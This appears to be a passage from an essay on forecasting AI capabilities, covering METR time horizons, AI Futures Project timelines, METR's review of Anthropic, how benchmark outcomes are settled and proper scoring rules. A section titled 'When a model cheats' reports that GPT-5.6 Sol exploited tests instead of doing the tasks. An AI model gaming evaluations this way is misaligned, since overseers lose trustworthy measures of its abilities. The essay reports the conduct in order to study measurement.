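Extrapolation also requires a test that can measure the newest models. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that 12 hours is close to the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure, and that longer tasks are expensive to build. The latest points, which matter most to a forecaster, are therefore the noisiest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that even a well-measured horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. METR also depends on developers because it needs access to a model to measure it, and a company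 that delays a release moves that model to a later date on the chart.

### The AI Futures Project's models

A forecast of a 92-hour horizon does not establish when AI will be able to take over a job. AI Futures Project tries to estimate this using a milestone it calls the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

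In the first version of its current model, from around the end of 2025, the group made its forecast by extending METR's trend. It had to estimate the present horizon, how fast that horizon was doubling, whether the doublings would speed up, and what horizon an automated coder would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the last estimate can matter. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon needed, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. With the four-month doubling time he also adopted in that update, this change alone removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

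By August 2026, AI Futures Project had become less satisfied with this method. It said nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. It added two other methods for forecasting the milestone, one based on uplift and one on revenue. Each author decides how much weight to give the three methods.

The group prefers the uplift method, which extrapolates the growth in the extra speed that AI gives programmers (uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these values, the automated coder would arrive about 21 months after August, around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring that date forward by about six months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the group's full model,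 would instead delay it by less than four months.

Kokotajlo used his judgment to choose each number from some evidence. His starting uplift of 2 lies between the low end of METR's study of programmers, which was almost no speed-up, and the average of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey. He also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all AI research work, not only coding. Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey answers were based on Claude Mythos, a model that was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

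The staff surveys are weak evidence for a forecast. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the detail and framing of its questions. Revenue is easier to measure, but harder to connect to coding ability. The group finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. It extends that relationship, then guesses how much revenue a company will have when it develops an automated coder.

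The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research by doing more of the coding, which brings the next round of automation sooner. The authors give each parameter a range of values and run the model many times with different combinations to produce a distribution of dates. Then they adjust the result by hand. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo moved his dates one month earlier after comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judging that they were moving at about 75% of the predicted speed.

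Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for confidence. But the methods are not fully separate, because he chose the parameters for all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

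Developers' opinions also enter the forecasts. One reason the April update gives for expecting faster progress is that some company researchers whom the group respects still expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did. The group gave this little weight, but it means that developers' mistakes can spread to an independent forecast.

The group's forecast dates moved earlier at every update in 2026. The table lists two milestones because in November the group focused on a later one, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

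| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The August update changed the dates only slightly. The group has since clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

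### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision followed a study in which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October. Survey panels and forecasting platforms could not have taken these models into account.

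METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

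The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

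METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

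METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR reached its own conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the data Anthropic supplied, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

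Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7; added to 1, that gives their estimate of 1.7. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers' models, the same calculation gives 1.3.

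A speed-up of 1.7 was far more than the group had expected. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By the group's estimate, the speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The group's forecasts shifted by more than five months, and Lifland's median shifted by about three years.

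The authors tried several methods, and these gave different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
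| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement on 2027 is weak evidence because most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic. The earliest date, February, is also questionable. Fewer than one in 25 of the model's August runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the February forecast comes from the parameter combinations that the authors had considered least likely. When the authors also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They investigated why their model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion.

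thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going. If he is right, independent forecasters lost time by waiting for METR to confirm what the developers had said. But they had good reason to wait, since both companies benefit when investors believe that progress is fast.

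## How the outcome of a forecast is settled

To score a forecast, an evaluator needs a figure for what happened. For AI capabilities, this figure usually comes from a benchmark run and depends on the version of the tasks, the software around the model and the rules for what counts as a success. Changing any of these can change the forecast's measured error.

### Two outcomes for OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 ordinary computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, which made the error 6.3 points, and called the forecast fairly close. It later changed the outcome to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points.

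The same revision made other forecasters look better. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) at one point showed a median of 70.8% from ten people, and the error of that median fell from 4.5 points to 1.8. The two groups' errors were fairly close with the first outcome, but the survey's was about seven times as large with the second. The revision can also change which of two forecasts is more accurate. For example, a forecast of 65% is more accurate than one of 72% if the outcome is 66.3%, but less accurate if the outcome is 72.6%.

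The two figures probably reflect different views of what should count. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market tied to the survey, accepts any AI system, including a model that works with extra software. One trader had thought the question covered only models, and another had not noticed that the leaderboard showed only one category of system by default. The higher figure matches the reported score of a system that makes several attempts at each task and has a model choose among them. As with SWE-bench Verified, the rules forbid using the official grader to pick the best attempt. A trader argued that the leading system followed the rules because it chose without using the grader. The market was settled on the 70–80% bracket. An outcome of 66.3% would have fallen in the bracket below.

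Binksmith and colleagues give the human score as 72.4%, so whether AI counts as having overtaken people on this benchmark in 2025 also depends on which outcome is used.

The tasks changed during the year as well. In July XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, upgraded the benchmark in place after collecting about 300 reports of problems. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that some websites had begun to block automated visitors and some graders rejected correct work. For example, a system asked to double-space two paragraphs could be marked wrong for leaving the blank line between them alone, which was a reasonable choice. Some testers had also altered the tasks to get higher scores.

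A Manifold trader compared results on the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original version and about 36% on the new one, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Because one score rose and the other fell, no single adjustment can convert original scores into new ones. Lifland, who was judging the survey's outcomes, at first said that only the original version should count, and that he would estimate a score or cancel the question if nobody supplied one. Traders later concluded that scores on the new version counted.

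### Corrected, flawed and leaked problems

Epoch AI made a larger correction to its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the full review in June led to 135 problems being corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the earlier set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a news site, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The correction therefore matters more for forecasts of a particular score than for forecasts of which model will lead.

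The correction of FrontierMath's problems also complicates one of the survey's most accurate forecasts. The median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, but that outcome came from the uncorrected problems. The best model of 2025 would probably have scored higher on the corrected ones, which would make the forecast look too low. Respondents predicted a score that someone would report by a deadline, so 40.7% is the fair figure for scoring them. The corrected problems are better for judging how well respondents foresaw mathematical ability.

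An evaluator can only recalculate old scores if someone has kept the models' answers or can run the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an example of each. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one problem, so it regraded the saved answers. Another problem had a faulty statement, so it gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. Outsiders can't do the same for a score that a developer measured privately.

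SWE-bench Verified has two kinds of flaw that can shift scores in opposite directions. OpenAI's annotators had checked its problems before release, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and lower the scores of capable models. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises a model's score if it remembers the answers. A model that remembers the original fix may pass a test that wrongly rejects every other fix.

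The survey's median forecast for this benchmark was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and the models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems. The higher error rate that OpenAI reported makes the explanation more plausible, but nobody knows what an uncontaminated model would have scored on correct tests.

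### Different test software

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a record of its earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can draw on at each step. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high by the first score and about 20 points too low by the second. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which suits comparisons between models. If the question were about the best score anyone can get from Astra, it would have to be settled using the 99.9% figure.

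Scores on OSWorld have a similar spread. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on its own, depending on how many steps it could take. Inside a larger system called Agent S2.5, the same model reached 56.0%.

Sometimes a question's starting value and its outcome come from different test set-ups. The AI Digest survey gave later respondents a FrontierMath score of about 24% for o3, which came from OpenAI's internal tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's runs. The highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%. Someone who projected progress from 24% therefore started about five percentage points too high by the measure used to settle the forecast.

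### When a model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model passes a test by exploiting it instead of doing the task. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
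| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If it discards the cheating attempts, it has no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. If it counts them as successes, the result lies far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

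The choice of rule can also decide which trend forecast looks right. METR published these results on 26 June 2026, 214 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. A doubling time of 197 days from that release gives a forecast of 11.3 hours for the publication date, exactly METR's standard figure. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 28 hours, which is roughly as many doublings above 11.3 hours as it is below 71 hours. The faster trend is closer if the outcome is taken to be 71 hours. The slower trend matches 11.3 hours exactly, but that is only weak evidence for it, because both forecasts fall within the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

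METR also used the long-term trend, along with other benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. This is reasonable when a measurement fails, but an evaluator can't use that judgment to score a trend forecast, because the judgment is already based partly on the trend.

### What developers control

Questions about the "best score" usually depend on published results, and developers often decide what gets published. The survey's outcome for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, came from Anthropic. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic used only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, or 82%. Including the missing task would have changed the score only slightly, to 80% or 82.5%. A decision not to publish would have mattered much more. Many respondents expected companies to keep high Cybench scores quiet to avoid scrutiny,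 so their forecasts reflected expectations about disclosure as well as skill. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the forecasts were too low.

A published best score can also be too low because nobody has tested the best model. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, the outcome of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The published best is also too low when a developer keeps a stronger model in-house. That developer's staff could therefore do better than outsiders on such questions without being any better at foreseeing progress.

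Developers can influence outside evaluations too. METR disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the result, but anyone using such an evaluation to settle a forecast should know that its publication required the developer's approval.

A developer has the most control when a question depends on its own risk categories. Under OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, its staff rated models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report a high persuasion rating, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including restricting political campaigning and investigating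 misuse. The survey's judges then left the question unresolved.

The same question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, has a forecast of 15%. The judges could have settled the question as "no" on the grounds that OpenAI reported no high rating, which would have favoured the lower forecast. They could also have argued that the forecasters assumed OpenAI would continue to rate persuasion. Both readings are defensible, but cancelling the question means nobody learns whether 15% was a better forecast than 40%.

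The change of framework affected other questions unevenly. OpenAI had already raised its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, so the judges could settle those questions as "yes". In May 2025 the judges expected to cancel the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently, but they eventually settled it as "yes". The median forecast for that question had been only 30%, so cancelling the question would have removed a poor forecast from the record.

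### Gaps in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much public evidence there is for forecasts of this kind. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems and the evidence available on 12 August 2026.

Many forecasts assume that more training compute leads to longer time horizons. Testing this requires both figures for the same systems, and Costa found both for only seven. The 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, all had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Most of the 27 closed systems had a horizon, but 19 of them had no compute estimate. More data of the same kind would not help, because which figures are missing depends on what developers choose to disclose.

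The measurements also come from very few sources. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa calculates that this is as concentrated as having fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's tasks differ from real work in some important way, a forecast that extends METR's data and an outcome that METR measures will have the same error, and the forecast will look more accurate than it is.

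Costa also compared METR's two versions of its task suite, using seven systems that METR had measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, horizons on the new suite rose 1.206 times as fast as on the old one, so a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. At that rate, if horizons doubled every 120 days on the old suite, they would double about every 100 days on the new one. A forecast that was correct for the old suite would then be too low for the new one by a factor of about 2.4 after two years, even if both suites had given the same horizon at the start.

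The evidence for this difference is weak. Costa's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.021, which is almost no difference, to 1.390. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems partly because the planned analysis needed them. The percentages describe those systems, and a different selection might give less extreme figures. Costa also had only public evidence, so the audit cannot show how well developers could forecast from their own records.

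### Criteria too vague to settle

Better data cannot settle a forecast whose wording allows several answers. Predictions about the share of code that AI writes, such as Amodei's, have this problem. Suppose a programmer's AI tool produces 900 lines and the programmer types 100. The programmer discards 700 of the tool's lines and commits the other 200 (saves them to the project's permanent record) along with the 100 typed by hand. AI wrote 90% of the lines produced but 67% of the lines committed. If the programmer rewrote half of the tool's 200 remaining lines before committing them, AI's share of the committed lines could be as low as 33%, depending on who gets credit for a rewritten line.

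The answer also depends on whose code counts. If AI writes 90% of the code at a company that produces 1% of all code, and 20% everywhere else, AI's overall share is about 21%. The company can only estimate how much code AI writes elsewhere, though it can count its own lines.

Experienced forecasters also make predictions that are hard to settle. Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write, "from scratch", a paper that could get into a top theoretical computer science or mathematics journal or conference. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but in *Hurtling through 2026* she says the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed. She had not specified how much human help was allowed, and "could" leaves open whether a journal has to accept the paper.

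Even a forecast of a precisely defined quantity can be hard to settle if nobody can measure that quantity well. AI Futures Project believes that uplift grew significantly during 2025, yet its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, because it had since lowered the earlier figure. The group suggests that *AI 2027* was therefore "arguably" graded too harshly.

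## How forecasts are scored

A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and one does. The forecaster leaned the wrong way but didn't rule the event out. The size of the penalty depends on the rule, and under some rules forecasters do better by reporting a probability they don't believe.

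### Scoring a probability

The obvious penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the 30% forecast this distance, the absolute error, is 0.70. The Brier score squares it:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast scores 0.49, and it would have scored 0.09 if no system had passed. As Metaculus points out, someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

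Another common rule, the log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The 30% forecast scores 1.20, but would have scored 0.36 if no system had passed. Lower scores are again better, except on Metaculus, which reverses the sign. The same formula gives a language model's loss on a single token.

To see how each rule affects honesty, suppose the forecaster really believes the chance is 30% and is deciding what to report. The expected penalty is 0.3 times the penalty if the event happens plus 0.7 times the penalty if it doesn't:

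| Reported probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% (the true belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If scores are based on absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. The best report is 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above 50%. With the Brier score, the same forecaster's expected penalty for reporting a probability q is 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is smallest when q is 0.3, the forecaster's actual belief.

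A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

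Honest forecasts score best only on average. On the single question above, someone who had said 99% would have scored 0.0001, far better than the honest forecast of 30%. The boldest forecast in the right direction always gets the best score on a single question, so one bold prediction that came true is little evidence of skill.

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.61. At 0.1%, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log score rises to 6.91. At zero, the log score is infinite, which makes the forecaster's average infinite too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts of solar flares. Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities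 between 0.1% and 99.9%. Because proper scoring rules penalize errors differently, two of them can rank the same forecasters differently.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

A forecast of a benchmark score contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or lower, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise.

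Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a benchmark score of 70, 40% to 80 and 30% to 90, and the score turns out to be 70. For any threshold between 70 and 80, the forecaster gave a 30% chance that the score would fall below it, which it did, so the squared error is again 0.49. Over ten points that adds up to 4.9. For thresholds between 80 and 90, the forecast was 70%, so the squared error is 0.09, which adds up to 0.9. Below 70 and above 90 the forecaster was certain and correct, so the CRPS is 5.8 points.

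For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. Someone who had answered "80" would have scored 10, worse than the forecaster who gave a distribution. If the benchmark score had been 80, the single number would have scored a perfect 0 and the distribution 1.8. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends the CRPS partly because it can compare single numbers and distributions directly.

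The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so an evaluator can't average a score in percentage points with one in months. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which turns 5.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100 into 0.058. But the rescaled score depends on the range the question writer chose, and a needlessly wide range makes every forecast look more accurate.

The log score also works for numeric forecasts, using the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome instead of a probability. It gives no credit for being close, so a forecaster who puts all the probability between 78 and 79 gets the same infinite penalty whether the result is 80 or 20. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

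Many surveys ask only for a few quantiles, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores each one separately. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y:

pinball loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

If a forecaster gives 85 as their 90th percentile, a result of 95 carries a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while a result of 75 carries a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising the answer to 86 would reduce the penalty by 0.9 if the result is higher and increase it by 0.1 if the result is lower. The change lowers the expected penalty only if the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher result is above 10%, in which case 85 wasn't their true 90th percentile.

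The pinball loss for a median is half the absolute error, so absolute error is a fair way to score the AI Digest survey, which asked for medians. When used to score probabilities, however, absolute error encourages people to exaggerate them. Averaging the pinball loss over every quantile and doubling it gives the CRPS. An evaluator who has only the three quartiles can average over those instead to get a rough CRPS without guessing the shape of the tails.

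A scoring rule for ranges must account for their width, because anyone can capture the outcome with a wide enough range. Gneiting and Raftery give a proper rule that does this. For a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the result, the penalty is its width plus four times the distance by which it missed. If the result is 80, a range of 70 to 90 has a penalty of 20. A range of 84 to 88 also has a penalty of 20, because its width adds 4 and its miss of 4 adds 16.

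### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score combines the forecaster's accuracy with the difficulty of the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973:

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this discrimination, which avoids confusion with the resolution of a question, meaning the decision on how it turned out. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how many of the events happened, so it is the same for everyone who answered the same questions.

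Suppose a forecaster estimates the chances of 20 events. They give ten events a 30% chance, and four of those happen. They give the other ten an 80% chance, and eight of those happen. Overall, 60% of the events happen.

- The calibration error is the average of (0.3 − 0.4)² and (0.8 − 0.8)², which is 0.005.
- Discrimination is the average of (0.4 − 0.6)² and (0.8 − 0.6)², which is 0.04.
- Outcome uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

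The average Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. For example, someone who had answered 60% to all 20 questions would have had no calibration error, but also no discrimination, and would have scored 0.24.

The evaluator has to group similar forecasts to do this calculation, and the grouping can change the result. If forecasts of 28% and 33% are in one group, the calibration error may look smaller than if they are separate. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method that chooses the groups automatically, so an analyst can't pick groups that make the forecasts look better calibrated. The method can't make up for a lack of data, though. With ten forecasts in a group, as here, four events instead of three could easily be luck.

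### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

If events on one list happen 10% of the time, a forecaster can answer 10% to every question and average a Brier score of 0.09. On a list where each event has a 30% chance, even a forecaster who knows this can expect to do no better than 0.21. The first forecaster gets a much better (lower) score without knowing more. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same questions. Developers decide what to predict about their own models, and visitors to a forecasting platform pick the questions they like, so their raw averages partly reflect those choices.

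A skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. In the 20-question example, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.205/0.24, or about 0.15, compared with someone who always says 60%. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Metaculus compares its users with a flat baseline, which gives every outcome the same probability, and admits that this is easy to beat. For AI capabilities, a baseline that assumes the trend continues is much harder to beat than one that treats every score as equally likely.

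Skill scores that divide a forecaster's score by a baseline's are usually not proper, even if the underlying rule is. Suppose the baseline for one question is 10%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's error count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 30% would get the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.5%. This incentive to misreport fades when the evaluator instead divides the forecaster's average score by the baseline's average over many independent questions. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it removes the incentive, because the forecaster can't influence the number being subtracted.

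Metaculus' Peer score uses subtraction. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people forecast the event in the running example:

| Forecast | Log score | Average log score of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.60 | −60 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.86 | +16 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.95 | +44 |

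The three Peer scores add up to zero, as Peer scores always do. A hard question raises everyone's log score by a similar amount, and the subtraction cancels that out, so forecasters aren't penalized for answering hard questions.

Forecasters can still raise their Peer scores by choosing questions where the others are careless or haven't updated in months. In Metaculus tournaments, skipping a question earns zero points, the same as an average performance, so forecasters benefit from skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than average. Peer scores also require several forecasters to answer the same question. Developers rarely answer the questions that independent groups answer, so their forecasts can usually be compared only with a baseline forecast.

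### Hit rates

Public reviews of AI predictions rarely use any of these rules. Most count how many predictions came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

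Half credit changes a score most when there are many partial hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the authors counted two hits and five partial hits, so the hit rate is 20% without half credit and 45% with it. They count a prediction as a partial hit when, for example, it named the right trend but the wrong company, or when a figure approached a threshold without crossing it. They publish a reason for each grade and advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits, because the authors are grading their own work.

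A hit rate doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Ten predictions that each had a 90% chance of coming true should produce about nine hits, and ten that each had a 20% chance should produce about two, even if the second list took far more insight. The easiest way to raise a hit rate is therefore to predict things that are almost certain. The State of AI Report makes this point and states a preference for unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Its predictions have no probabilities attached, so readers can't check how unlikely those events were.

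Evaluators can also score each forecast as a hit or a miss by checking which side of 50% it was on. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that this rule is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting a probability, but they can misreport it without penalty as long as it stays on the same side of 50%. The 30% forecast for an event that happened counts as one miss, and so would a forecast of 1%.

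### Signed errors and the pace of progress

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive average means the forecasts were too high on average. This average measures bias rather than accuracy. If one forecast is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, their average error is zero. A forecaster can also improve a poor average by deliberately erring in the opposite direction the next year.

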